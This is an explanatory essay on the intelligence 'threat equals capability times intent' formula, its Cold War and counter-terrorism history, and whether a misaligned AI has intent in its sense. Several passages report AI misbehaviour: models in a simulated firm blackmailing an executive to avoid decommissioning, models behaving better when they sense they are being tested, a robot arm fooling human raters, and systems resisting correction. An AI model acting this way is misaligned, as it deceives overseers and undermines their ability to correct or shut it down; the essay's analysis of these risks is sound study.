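# The intent-times-capability threat formula and whether a misaligned AI has intent in its sense

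## What does the threat formula say, and why is a misaligned AI a hard case for it?

In intelligence and defence analysis, the threat formula is the rule of thumb that the threat an actor poses equals its capability multiplied by its intent. Capability is what the actor can do with its means, skills and resources. Intent is roughly what it aims to do. J. David Singer, an American political scientist, published the equation in 1958. In 1998, Richard Betts, an American scholar of intelligence, wrote of capability and intent in the US Army War College's journal, Parameters, that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero."

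Vandepeer's *Rethinking Threat* (2011), a doctoral thesis on how American, British and Australian agencies assess threats, takes Betts's sentence as a motto and then argues against relying on it. Vandepeer's claim is that two questions, what an adversary can do and what it intends to do, have framed analysts' work for decades, not that analysts literally multiply the answers. Greenhough, a career defence analyst, recalls in *The origin of threat assessment* that colleagues widely accepted the adage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank study of AI and global security, still opens its chapter on threat with the same equation.

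Analysts first applied the formula to states and later to terrorist groups. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers or deployers did not intend, is neither. It may run in a country's own data centres, on behalf of that country's own companies or ministries, with no foreign power involved. It is far from obvious whether such a system has intent in the formula's sense. The answer matters because the formula multiplies intent by capability, so if intent is zero, the threat is zero however capable the system is.

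### The arithmetic of zero

Suppose an analyst scores each factor from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as any actor has). The numbers below are invented, but the pattern holds for any other numbers.

| Actor | Capability | Intent | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-armed ally | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile group without means | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Middling rival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Well-armed hostile state | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

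The threat formula multiplies intent by capability, which reflects the common-sense idea that an attack requires both. France's nuclear submarines could destroy London, but British analysts do not count France as a threat because they put its intent towards Britain at zero. A sect that wants to destroy London but has no weapons, money or skill also scores zero. Adding intent and capability would give a silly ranking, with France and the sect each scoring 0.9, just behind a rival with middling intent and capability at 1.0.

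Because the formula multiplies intent by capability, the effect of a change in capability also depends on the level of intent. If an actor's capability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the threat rises from 0.45 to 0.81 when intent is 0.9, but only from 0.05 to 0.09 when intent is 0.1. When intent is zero, the threat stays at zero however much capability rises. An analyst who scores an AI's intent as zero will therefore calculate zero threat, even as the AI's capability keeps growing.

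Because a zero for either factor makes the threat zero, governments can also remove a threat by removing either the capability or the intent. Greenhough reads the end of the Cold War as a case of the latter, since the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the intent while the estimated capability stayed. But a score of zero for intent is a judgement about one moment, and intent can return while the weapons remain. The zero did not last in this case. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, again named Russia among the hostile states threatening the country, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

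### Threat, risk and hazard

In a burglary, the burglar's capability is a crowbar, some practice with locks and a free evening, and the intent is to get in and take the silver. Capability and intent together make the burglar a threat. The weak lock on the back door is a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the target that allows harm, and the loss of the silver is the consequence.

The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula common in American national security work, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Since threat is itself intent times capability, zero intent means zero threat and therefore zero risk, however weak the lock or valuable the silver. The study warns readers to treat the equation as a heuristic and not as a law of nature, partly because the factors influence one another, as when burglars choose houses with bad locks.

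A hazard is a source of harm that need not involve anyone's intent, such as a flood or an electrical fire. The threat formula multiplies intent by capability, so it gives a river a score of zero, even though a river can flood a house. The formula is therefore the wrong tool for assessing rivers, and that work is left to engineers and insurers.

Practitioners use these words more loosely than the definitions suggest. Greenhough treats risk and threat as interchangeable. The Federation of American Scientists defines threat in terms of actors, intentions and capabilities, but then gives polio as an example of something that once posed a high threat. A virus has no intentions, so it should score zero under the study's own equation of intent times capability. This inconsistency is harmless for polio, where everyone agrees on what to do, but less so for AI, where people disagree about whether it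 has intent, like the burglar, or has none, like the river.

### How a system acquires a goal nobody wrote down

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and another programmer can read them to find out what the machine will do. Modern AI systems mostly do not work this way. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains the difference for a defence readership. The systems are neural networks, collections of as many as trillions of numbers that jointly turn an input into an output. Developers set those numbers through training rather than by hand.

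A language model starts as a set of more or less arbitrary numbers. The developers feed in a stretch of text, the model guesses the next word, and a procedure measures the error and shifts every number slightly to reduce it. They repeat this across a huge body of writing. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, a checker scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to a high score more likely. According to CNAS, a growing share of progress at the frontier has come from this stage since late 2024.

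Nobody types in a goal during training. The developers pick the examples and the scoring rule, and the resulting behaviour is whatever the adjusted numbers produce. If what scores well differs from what the developers wanted, training reinforces what scores well. In one experiment that CNAS describe, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using the approval of people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp to the people watching, so they approved, which reinforced the behaviour.

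"Goal" here means only an outcome that a system's actions reliably work towards. Whether having such a goal amounts to intent is disputed, so the word should not be taken to imply an answer.

### Misuse, mistake and unintended goal

People who warn about dangerous AI may have quite different things in mind, and the threat formula handles them very differently.

The formula handles misuse of AI easily. In a speech that CNN (2025) reported, McCallum said that would-be terrorists already try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that a year later he said terrorists were already exploiting AI to improve their ability to attack. In such cases the intent belongs to the terrorist, and the AI counts as part of the terrorist's capability, as explosives and money do. The sect in the table has intent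 0.9 and capability 0. If a chatbot's help raises its capability to 0.3, the threat rises from 0 to 0.27. The formula also works for a foreign service that secretly tampers with a model. The compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, as CNAS point out, but it acts on behalf of another party, its principal, and analysts know how to think about principals.

The formula does not cover mistakes. In 1991 an error in the timing software of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran caused it to miss an incoming Scud, and 28 American soldiers died. This was a hazard, an equipment failure that can be explained without intent, and the remedy was better equipment. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. The 1991 fault was in conventional software, but an AI can fail in the same way when it is set to do the right thing and makes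 a mistake.

An AI can also learn a goal that its developers did not intend. Researchers trained a software agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge, clearing the obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin, and no test on the original courses could have exposed the difference, because both goals produced the same behaviour there.

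CNAS distinguishes this from a mistake by considering what happens when the system improves. A better Patriot misses fewer Scuds, while a better coin-runner gets to the wrong place sooner. The paper's military example is a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things and gets better at finding them as its skill increases. Under the threat formula, harm should grow with capability when an actor's intent is above zero, whereas harm from plain incompetence shrinks as capability grows. This does not prove that the coin-runner intends anything, but it suggests that classing such a system with the faulty missile battery misses something about how it behaves.

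It is hard to tell from a single incident whether a system made a random error or has a wrong goal. A missile fired at a friendly aircraft looks the same whether the system misread the radar or had learned the wrong idea of a target. The difference appears over many cases, since a wrong goal keeps producing errors in the same direction and random errors don't.

### The puzzle

In MI5's annual threat update in October 2025, McCallum discussed states and terrorists, then turned to "non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might one day evade human oversight and control. He disclaimed any Hollywood scenario and said that AI might never "mean" Britain harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The House of Lords Library reproduced the passage in a briefing for a parliamentary debate. His statement is sensible in ordinary English, but it is close to a contradiction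 under the threat formula if intent is read as meaning harm. Something that never means harm has zero intent, so multiplying by its capability still gives zero threat, and it should not appear in a threat update at all.

In his 2026 speech, McCallum listed the development of AI as a threat alongside Iran and Russia, according to Reuters, and announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, according to Khanna. Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) covers a speech on 5 December 2026 in which a British spy chief spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks" and urged developers to open their laboratories to testing. These speeches don't show that the security services think AI systems have intent. Much of the concern is about terrorist misuse and cyber attacks, and the formula can handle both.

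If a misaligned AI has no intent, its threat score is zero however capable it is, the same as the French submarines. An analyst can consistently accept this and call the system a hazard, like a flood. But CNAS warns that a misaligned system may take sustained, mutually reinforcing steps towards the wrong objective, and that it is more likely than a merely unreliable system to resist correction. People who plan for floods have never had to allow for this, because floods do not adapt to get around flood walls.

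If a misaligned AI does have intent, analysts must say whose intent it is. In June 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic put leading models into a simulated firm with access to staff email. In one scenario, the model discovered an executive's affair and could use it to avoid being decommissioned. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. The House of Lords Library stresses that the models in this study had harmless business goals. Nobody at the simulated firm wanted the blackmail and no foreign service had ordered it, so the intent belonged either to the model or to no one. Critics call the scenario contrived, and CNAS accepts that misbehaviour in real deployments has so far been milder, but an analyst applying the formula to that model would still have to make a judgement about intent.

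The Federation of American Scientists traces part of the disagreement to different views of what AI is. People who see it as a powerful but normal technology take humans, or humans working with AI, as the actors, so the intent is always a person's. People who expect increasingly autonomous systems think the AI could become an actor with its own aims. Fears about losing control of AI seem exaggerated if the first group is right, but if the second is right, a framework designed for misuse leaves out threats from the AI itself.

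Even an analyst who joins the second group has to find out what the system's intent is, without the usual sources such as stolen cabinet minutes or defectors. Engineers cannot simply read a goal off the trillion numbers that make up a model. They can watch how the system behaves in tests, but CNAS cite evidence that models are less likely to misbehave when they detect that they are being tested. On some of these tests, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more.

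## Where did the formula come from, and how did it enter doctrine?

The threat formula first appeared as an equation in Singer's article on disarmament, "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma". The Journal of Conflict Resolution published it in March 1958, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals. Singer wrote that threat-perception equals estimated capability times estimated intent, a longer version than the one analysts now quote. He was interested in how rival governments see each other, so a government's beliefs about its rival mattered more than the truth.

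### Singer's way out of an arms race

The dilemma in Singer's title is a loop in which governments that fear each other buy weapons, and each side's new weapons give the other more to fear. It is an example of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. It is hard to start unwinding an arms race by reducing either weapons or fear, because governments won't give up weapons while they fear a rival and will keep fearing a rival that is still armed.

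Both factors in the equation are estimates because neither government can know the other's capability or intent for certain. Rivals hide their arsenals, and a plan for war may be known to only a few people or may not exist yet. The product is a perception because it describes what the estimating government believes, and that government will act on its belief whether or not it is right. In a passage Vandepeer quotes, Singer describes decision-makers as conscious of their responsibility "for the protection of the nation from outside ...". That responsibility gives them good reason to assume the worst when the evidence is thin.

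Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two rival states each have a capability of 0.6 and an intent of only 0.1, so the true threat from each is 0.06. Each government sees a secretive neighbour with a large army and guesses 0.7 for both factors, which makes the perceived threat 0.49, about eight times the true figure. Both buy more weapons. A year later, each puts the other's capability at 0.8 and, taking the build-up as a sign of hostile plans, raises its estimate of intent to 0.8. The perceived threat has risen to 0.64, although neither side has become more inclined to attack.

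In this example, intent and capability are not independent, because each government treats the other's weapons as evidence of intent. The formula makes the two look more separate, since an analyst can score one without considering the other.

The equation suggests a way out of the loop. As Greenhough explains, a government's perception of threat falls to zero if its estimate of either factor does, so a peacemaker can work on whichever is easier to reduce. Singer chose capability, proposing that governments transfer their weapons to United Nations custody instead of dismantling them or converting them to other uses. If the transfer cut each side's estimate of the other's capability from 0.8 to 0.1, the perceived threat in the example would drop from 0.64 to 0.08, even if neither side changed its estimate of the other's intent.

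Governments never adopted the idea. Its obvious weakness is that a state that hands over its bombs keeps the engineers and factories that made them, so a suspicious rival would not leave its capability near zero for long. But the reasoning holds wherever capability is easier to check or limit than intent. A misaligned AI may well be such a case, because it is hard to tell what goal a trained network has.

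### What intelligence officers did before 1958

Intelligence agencies were already considering both capabilities and intentions before Singer published the formula. In the first decades of the twentieth century, British intelligence officers mostly counted enemy forces and took little interest in what enemy governments wanted. Michael Goodman, a historian whom Vandepeer cites, dates the start of a change to the mid-1920s. Vandepeer finds that by December 1928 British officials were formally assessing both the capabilities and the intentions of a foreign state, in a paper on Germany's military situation.

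The same pair of ideas appears in Edwin Schwien's *Combat Intelligence*, an American manual of 1936. Schwien used the German Second Army at the start of the First World War to explain the difference between what an enemy can do and what it intends to do. The distinction was therefore already in print when Singer became the first to write it as an equation, which made it easy to remember.

American officers of Schwien's time had firm views about whether to rely on an enemy's intentions or capabilities, and Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates* describes how they formed them. Intelligence officers had once estimated the enemy commander's mission and deduced his likely moves from it. The US Army replaced this method after the First World War because it seemed to require too much clairvoyance and to encourage officers to rely on a single guess. Shortly before the Second World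 War, an instructor at the Command and General Staff School settled the argument with the example of the German general von Kluck. In the earlier war, von Kluck had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders, so even a correct reading of his intentions could have been out of date within hours.

The replacement was the doctrine of enemy capabilities. Suppose a commander has to hold a bridge and can place the troops in three ways. The intelligence officer reports that the enemy can attack across the river, go around by the forest road, bring up reinforcements or withdraw. The commander considers how each placement would fare against each enemy move and picks the one that best serves the mission, without having to know what the enemy commander wants.

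When the CIA began work in 1947, it had no comparable method, so it borrowed this one. Abbot Smith, a historian with experience of capabilities analysis, described the borrowing in 1956 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's in-house journal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had already defined an enemy capability in their dictionary of military terms as a course of action that the enemy was physically able to take and that would affect the commander's mission. Smith adapted this definition for use in Washington by replacing the commander's mission with the security interests of the United States. "Capability" therefore meant a particular thing that a country could do, such as invading a neighbour, rather than a general level of strength that an analyst might score from 0 to 1.

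Smith thought that working out what a nation could do was a teachable skill, though it still took judgement and some luck. He thought predicting what it would do, which he called prophecy, was also necessary, but dangerous.

### How intent got back in

The capabilities doctrine never eliminated judgements about intent. Any sizable country can do so many things that would affect American security that no one would read a full list. Smith said an estimate could leave out a capability if it was unimportant or if the country was unlikely to use it. The second reason is a judgement about intent, and leaving out a capability on that basis has the same effect as setting intent to zero in the threat formula.

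The army's own manual similarly expected the intelligence officer to tell the commander how likely the enemy was to use each capability, provided there was evidence to go on. Kehm complains that people too often forgot this part, and that colleagues had come to treat anyone who analysed intentions as an advocate of mind-reading or the ouija board.

Under that proviso about evidence, an officer who knew nothing about the enemy's intent left the capability on the list, and the commander planned for it. The threat formula instead requires the analyst to enter a number for intent even when it is unknown. This difference matters for AI because it is tempting to enter zero for an unfamiliar system whose intent nobody has established.

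In the 1950s, a Colonel Kirtland objected to planning around enemy capabilities alone. He argued that a commander who does so needs a preponderance of force and will always make a conservative decision. Kehm thought Kirtland's arguments had serious weaknesses and wanted more safeguards, but agreed that officers should weigh intentions as well as capabilities. Singer's equation expresses roughly this position. It would have Britain give low priority both to a nuclear attack by France, which has the weapons but no apparent intent to use them against Britain, and to attacks by sects that declare hostile aims but lack the means to carry them out.

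Smith and Kehm also disagreed about capability, which people often take to be the easy half of the formula. Smith distinguished what a country could do unopposed from what it could do against opposition. His example of the first was that China could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina. His example of the second was that China could take the island of Quemoy if Chinese Nationalist forces alone defended it. Kehm replied that the first kind has no practical meaning, since without opposition the Soviet Union could do almost anything. He argued that a capability exists only in stated circumstances and changes when they do, so the Soviet ability to start a war in Thailand depended on whether Thailand had the support of Burma and of its own treaty allies.

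In Kehm's view, a single capability score, such as the 0.9 for the well-armed ally, leaves out the most useful information, which is what the score assumes about everyone else. A score for an AI system's hacking ability likewise means little without a description of the target, because a system that can break into a badly run computer network may be unable to break into a well-run one.

### Estimating the Soviet Union

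By the late 1940s British and American officials were organizing their most important reports around intentions and capabilities. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for the British government, completed *Soviet Interests, Intentions and Capabilities* in August 1947. The report took capabilities to mean economic potential and the capacity to wage war, then described general Soviet policy and Soviet intentions region by region. Peter Davies, a historian whom Vandepeer quotes, calls Britain's postwar intelligence on the subject "alarmingly inadequate".

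The CIA's third National Intelligence Estimate, NIE-3, appeared in November 1950. Its stated purpose was to estimate Soviet capabilities and intentions, particularly when the Soviet Union might be ready for a general war.

NSC-68, a policy paper that went to President Truman in April of the same year, applied the same frame to both sides, comparing Soviet intentions and capabilities with American ones. The writers of intelligence estimates had much less freedom to do this. Smith complained in the CIA journal that military authorities discouraged intelligence officers from weighing American forces because that was the commander's job. As a result, he wrote, no national estimate covered how a Soviet invasion of western Europe would probably fare against the troops defending it.

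Allies disagreed mostly about intent. Vandepeer reports that Matthew Perl compared American and British assessments from around 1950 and found that they agreed about Soviet capabilities but differed about Soviet intentions. American agencies inferred intentions from Communist ideology, while the British looked at several factors, above all what the Soviet Union had actually done. Because the formula multiplies intent by capability, such a difference can greatly change the threat score. If two agencies both put capability at 0.8 but one puts intent at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, their scores are 0.72 and 0.40, and further discussion of tank numbers would not close the gap.

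None of this weakened the shared practice of judging threats by intent and capability. The JIC's large surveys of Soviet intentions and capabilities, which ran to seventy pages, often went to Washington word for word, and the British saw American estimates in return. Vandepeer thinks the exchange reinforced the practice on both sides.

But the JIC also identified a danger that did not fit the frame. In February 1962, between the Berlin and Cuban crises, it considered how a war with the Soviet Union might start. By then, both sides kept part of their nuclear forces on constant alert. The committee saw a remote risk that a missile might go off through "pure mechanical or electrical accident", or that someone might launch one through a misunderstanding without their government intending it. It also considered war by miscalculation, in which one side wrongly believed that the other had lost its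 nerve.

Such an accident can happen even if neither government wants war. Multiplying capability by an intent of zero would then give zero threat, yet the historian Peter Hennessy, whom Vandepeer cites, describes accident and miscalculation as the great preoccupation of British intelligence in this period. The committee evidently recognised that the way people set up a weapon can make it dangerous, whatever anyone intends. A misaligned AI poses a similar difficulty, though the comparison is imperfect because a missile that launches by accident is not pursuing a goal.

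### How "estimated" dropped out

Analysts today repeat a shorter version of Singer's equation. Greenhough heard from colleagues the adage that threat equals capability times intent, and Betts in 1998 also wrote of threat, capabilities and intentions without mentioning estimates or perception.

The abbreviation still changed the meaning, as Iraq shows. In 2002 the British and American governments estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. In Singer's terms, the estimated capability was high, so the perceived threat was high, and the estimate was wrong. The shorter version doesn't specify whether "capability" means what the governments believed in 2002 or what the inspectors found later. The first reading gives a serious threat, and the second gives almost none.

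Dropping "perception" also made the threat a property of the enemy alone, like the number of its tanks. In Singer's article, a threat is partly a fact about the government that feels threatened, so that government can change it, for instance by finding out more. Vandepeer partly restores the observer's role by naming three parties to any threat: the actor that threatens, the thing it threatens, and the analyst who decides that one threatens the other. The short version also omits Singer's loop, in which one side's weapons affect the other side's intent.

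Agencies were assessing capabilities and intentions before Singer wrote, so their practice shouldn't be read as a spoiled version of his equation. Vandepeer thinks the extent of Singer's influence would be impossible to determine. Analysts also still knew that they were estimating, since American agencies went on calling their main product a National Intelligence Estimate. But the word "estimated" has dropped out of the formula as people quote and teach it. An analyst who writes "intent: 0" beside an AI system appears to have recorded a fact, whereas "estimated intent: 0" at least prompts a colleague to ask what the estimate rests on.

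### Doctrine and national threat levels

Armed forces pass on this kind of rule through doctrine, the principles meant to guide how they act. The British Army once defined doctrine as "that which is taught". *Intelligence and Military Doctrine*, by Davies and Gustafson, describes how slowly the British wrote doctrine for intelligence. The army's field intelligence regulations of 1904 had ten pages on accounting for secret funds and one paragraph on the duties of intelligence staff. Joint intelligence doctrine, shared by the army, navy and air force, came only in 1999, with a second edition in 2003. The Ministry of Defence then ordered a "radical rewrite", rejected the first draft as not radical enough, and produced the third edition in 2011.

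Davies and Gustafson write about intelligence doctrine as a whole, but their account suggests how a formula could lose its qualifications. The highest-level British documents set out a philosophy for the use of force, followed by statements of principle, field manuals and handbooks of procedure. The writing becomes more like a checklist at each level down, and soldiers learn the checklists for examinations. Officers joke that nobody reads doctrine, but they are tested on it at each stage of promotion. A three-word formula fits easily into a checklist, but a remark that both factors are estimates, and that each side's estimates affect the other's, would probably be left out.

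The two terms spread well beyond manuals. American law defines foreign intelligence partly by them, and in its 2009 National Security Strategy the British government foresaw no state with "the intent and capability" to threaten the independence of the UK mainland. In Australia, a 1971 defence paper called it very unlikely that Indonesia would develop either a capability or an intention to mount a sustained attack on the Australian mainland during the decade, and said there would be years of warning if that changed. The formula worked as it should in this case because both factors were low, both would take time to rise, and there was an identifiable government to watch.

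Counter-terrorism officials then adopted the same terms. Britain set up the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre in 2003 to assess international terrorism and set threat levels. According to a 2006 government paper quoted by Vandepeer, those levels were based on current intelligence, recent events and what officials knew of terrorist intentions and capabilities. ProtectUK, a police website on counter-terrorism, still uses much the same wording, listing the factors as available intelligence, terrorist capabilities, terrorist intentions and timescale.

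This list is better than the bare formula in some respects. Including "available intelligence" restores some of what Singer's "estimated" did, because it makes the quality of the evidence part of the judgement. Including "timescale" allows for a group that may be harmless this month and dangerous next year. The list also doesn't require multiplying the factors, so officials can weigh them as they see fit.

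The UK's terrorism threat level is also a forecast of an event, whoever carries it out, rather than a threat score. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (October 2026) gives the level as SEVERE, meaning that an attack is highly likely in the next six months. People can check that forecast against what happens, which they can't do with a score of 0.81 for one hostile state. Officials could in principle forecast harm from a misaligned AI in the same way, without first settling whether the system intends anything. But the capabilities and intentions among the current British factors are those of terrorists, so an AI would count only as something that a terrorist uses.

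### From states to terrorist groups

James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1998 that America had struggled for 45 years with a dragon, meaning the Soviet Union, and after killing it found itself in a jungle full of poisonous snakes that were harder to keep track of. Vandepeer complains that agencies kept assessing these newer threats with the measures they had used for the Soviet Union.

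The thesis draws on declassified assessments, legislation, strategy papers, official inquiries and the academic literature on intelligence. Vandepeer, who was involved in defence science and military intelligence while writing it, concludes that the model changed little and drew little criticism in the five decades after Singer's article. Writers sometimes added opportunity (the access and circumstances that let an actor use a capability) or the target's vulnerability, but they kept intent and capability. Even the American National Intelligence Strategy of 2005, which asked for new methods of dealing with non-state threats, described the work as analysing capabilities and intentions.

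The quotations from three countries are strong evidence that the vocabulary stayed the same, but weaker evidence that the analysis did. Published strategy papers show little about how analysts work. Two agencies can both write "intent and capability" in a public paper while one relies on intercepted telephone calls and the other on guesswork.

Vandepeer's main argument is that the model is too simple for groups such as al-Qaeda because analysts developed it for states. A state has a population, a territory, a government and relations with other states. Analysts know roughly what even an unfamiliar state is like and where to find its capital. A terrorist group may cross borders, change shape and hide its existence.

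Even the name of a group can be ambiguous. Brian Jackson, a terrorism researcher whom Vandepeer cites, observed officials using "Al Qaeda" for people in direct contact with Osama bin Laden, for affiliated groups that received his support, and for strangers inspired by his statements. This ambiguity can distort the multiplication. Suppose the leaders have an intent of 0.9 but a capability of only 0.1 because they are in hiding, while a distant affiliate has an intent of 0.2 and a capability of 0.6. The threat is 0.09 from the leaders and 0.12 from the affiliate. An analyst who treats them as one group, taking the intent from the leaders' speeches and the capability from the affiliate's weapons, gets 0.54, although neither has both that intent and that capability.

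If the two do start to work together, scoring them separately understates the danger. Someone has to decide what counts as one actor before scoring it. With AI, the actor could be, for example, a trained model, a single running copy of it, or the model together with the tools and instructions a company has given it.

Vandepeer tests the model on attacks that agencies failed to prevent, such as those of 11 September 2001. Nineteen men linked to al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, while the fourth crashed in a field. Nearly 3,000 people died. An analyst using an assessment designed for states would have looked for weapons and forces. The hijackers had very little of either, and their most destructive weapons were the American passenger aircraft they seized that morning.

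The bombings on the Indonesian island of Bali in October 2002 killed 202 people, 88 of them Australians. The attackers belonged to Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant group in South-East Asia. An official Australian inquiry led by Philip Flood later concluded that the country's agencies should have known more, before December 2001, about the group's developing capabilities and intentions. On that account, the problem arose before analysts could apply the formula, since they cannot score the intent and capability of a group they have barely noticed.

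Vandepeer points out that Flood judged the agencies by the same two terms that the agencies used. Other inquiries also used these terms. The American commission on the 2001 attacks wanted a new centre to compare enemy capabilities and intentions with American defences, and Lord Butler's review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction looked at how well agencies had assessed the capabilities and intentions of Saddam Hussein and bin Laden. An inquiry that works in this way is much more likely to find that analysts misjudged capability or intent than that these were the wrong things to assess. Hindsight also makes the two terms look better than they are, because once a group has carried out an attack, everyone can see that it had both the capability and the intent.

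A defender of the formula could fairly object that all the cases, including the 2005 London bombings, are attacks that succeeded. Agencies using the same two terms also stopped plots, and a fair test of the model would count those too. Vandepeer considers this argument but declines to count successes against failures, preferring the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. That is reasonable, but it means the thesis shows less than its criticism of the model may suggest. It identifies places where the two terms give analysts little help with non-state groups, but it does not show that another model would have caught the hijackers.

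### A rule of thumb for new analysts

The usual reply to critics is that nobody meant the formula to be relied on so heavily. Glen Segell, an intelligence scholar whom Vandepeer cites, attributes its persistence to its success and its simplicity in training. Agencies have to replace the staff they lose, and a recruit who has learned to ask what an adversary can do and what it intends can start gathering useful information at once and learn the complications later. On this view, the two questions are a way of getting started, so it doesn't matter that capability and intent influence each other, or that nobody can say what an intent of 0.7 is.

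This point has considerable merit. Vandepeer accepts that analysts do not literally multiply intent by capability, and British officials use both terms to set threat levels, with sensible additions and no arithmetic. Most of the harm that multiplying by zero could cause never happens, because experienced analysts ignore silly answers.

The formula's simplicity makes it easy to teach but also hard to question. Vandepeer quotes William Odom, who directed America's National Security Agency in the 1980s, on how analysts absorb the preconceptions of the organisations they work in. A recruit whose first lesson is that a threat consists of capability and intent may not see a danger without obvious intent as a threat, and may pass it to another department without assessing it. Lord Butler wrote that intelligence techniques can be dangerous if their users do not recognise their limitations.

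The limitations hardly matter for an army massing on a border, because everyone agrees that its government can have intentions. Someone assessing a misaligned AI first has to decide whether it makes sense to ask what the system intends, and the training aid doesn't help with that because it does not define "intent".

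## What do threat analysts mean by intent, and how do they estimate it?

Analysts have used the word "intent" for decades without agreeing on what it means. *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011) is an Air University essay collection on intent for defence and intelligence staff. In its foreword, Hriar Cabayan, a US Defense Department official, observed that nearly everyone in the field considers intent essential, but that no coherent body of research addresses it.

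People who write about threats use "intent" in at least three senses, and an analyst can score the same actor's threat differently depending on which sense they use.

### Forecast, plan and ill will

Intent as forecast is what an actor can be expected to do in given circumstances. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, defined intentions in roughly this way in the 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) had described them as the ways in which a state feels it will act in a wide range of future contingencies. It added that these are usually not worked-out plans and that a state may not know what it would do. The 1976 definition refers only to what an actor will do, not to what it expects of itself, so it could cover an actor that has no view of its own future.

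American intelligence agencies made a forecast of this kind in 1978, according to Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries' intentions. The agencies estimated that a new set of Soviet leaders, who had not yet taken office, might use military power more assertively if they thought the balance of forces favoured them. The agencies did not need to find a Soviet plan to make this estimate.

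Under intent as plan, an actor intends an outcome if it selects actions in order to bring that outcome about. Yarhi-Milo similarly defines political intentions as an adversary's foreign policy plans for keeping or changing the status quo. In a clear case from the autumn of 2021, Vladimir Putin was preparing a large-scale assault on Ukraine, and American intelligence correctly anticipated it.

Two people can predict the same action by an adversary but disagree about whether it is part of a plan. In early 1978, for example, Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia to expel a Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, believed the Soviet Union was there because it had "a larger design in mind". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was exploiting targets of opportunity. Despite this disagreement, both could have forecast that Soviet forces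 would turn up in the next African war that offered an easy gain.

Intent as ill will requires a wish to harm the party threatened. Few scholars define intent this way, but adjectives such as "malign" and "hostile" can imply it, since they can mean either that a rival wishes a country harm or only that its plans would cause harm. In December 1938 the British Foreign Office concluded that Hitler and most of the Nazi Party regarded Britain as "Enemy No. 1". That judgement concerned ill will and left open what Germany would do and when. The head of MI5 used the same sense in 2025 when he said that AI might never "mean" Britain harm.

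A burglar usually has intent in the first two senses but not the third. Neighbours can predict what he will do if he finds the back door unlocked, and he chooses his tools to get the silver. But he has no ill will towards the householder and would much prefer the family to be away.

Analysts who agree on every fact about a state can still give it different threat scores if they use different senses of intent. Suppose a state with a capability of 0.8 neither plans to attack its neighbour nor dislikes it, but would probably seize a disputed port if the neighbour's government collapsed. An analyst who forecasts the state's behaviour might put intent at 0.5, for a threat of 0.4. One who looks for a plan might find only a few contingency papers and put intent at 0.1, for a threat of 0.08. One who looks for ill will would find none and put the threat at zero.

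### Why an actor wants something

Motive is the reason behind an intention. The burglar intends to take the silver, and the motive may be to pay off a gambling debt. Yarhi-Milo separates the two, as does Charles Glaser, an international relations theorist she draws on. Glaser distinguishes states that expand for security from those that expand for other reasons.

A state can plan a conquest without wanting conquest for its own sake. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains Japan's drive into China and South-East Asia before the Second World War partly by its need for supplies that would keep flowing in wartime. If an international authority could have guaranteed access to those supplies, this motive for seizing territory would have disappeared. But Japan did invade, and an analyst in 1937 would have been wrong to lower the estimate of its intent just because its motive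 was partly defensive.

Motive still matters to a forecast, because it affects where an actor will stop and what might persuade it to stop. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Vance judged that its main motive was defensive and that it had no long-term ambitions in the region beyond Afghanistan. Carter concluded the opposite and warned of further expansion into neighbouring countries. If Vance was right, reassurance might have worked, whereas a government that wanted more territory for its own sake would have seen reassurance as an opportunity to keep expanding.

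Ill will is a kind of motive. Requiring it for intent means requiring one particular reason for acting, and much aggression has had other reasons.

### Hostile intent at a checkpoint

The US military's standing rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, include a definition of hostile intent that soldiers may have to apply within seconds. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the military's *Operational Law Handbook*, defines it as "the threat of imminent use of force" against the United States, its forces or other designated people and property. It also covers a threat of force to impede the forces' mission. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and people at any level of command may judge whether the use of force is imminent, using the facts they know at the time.

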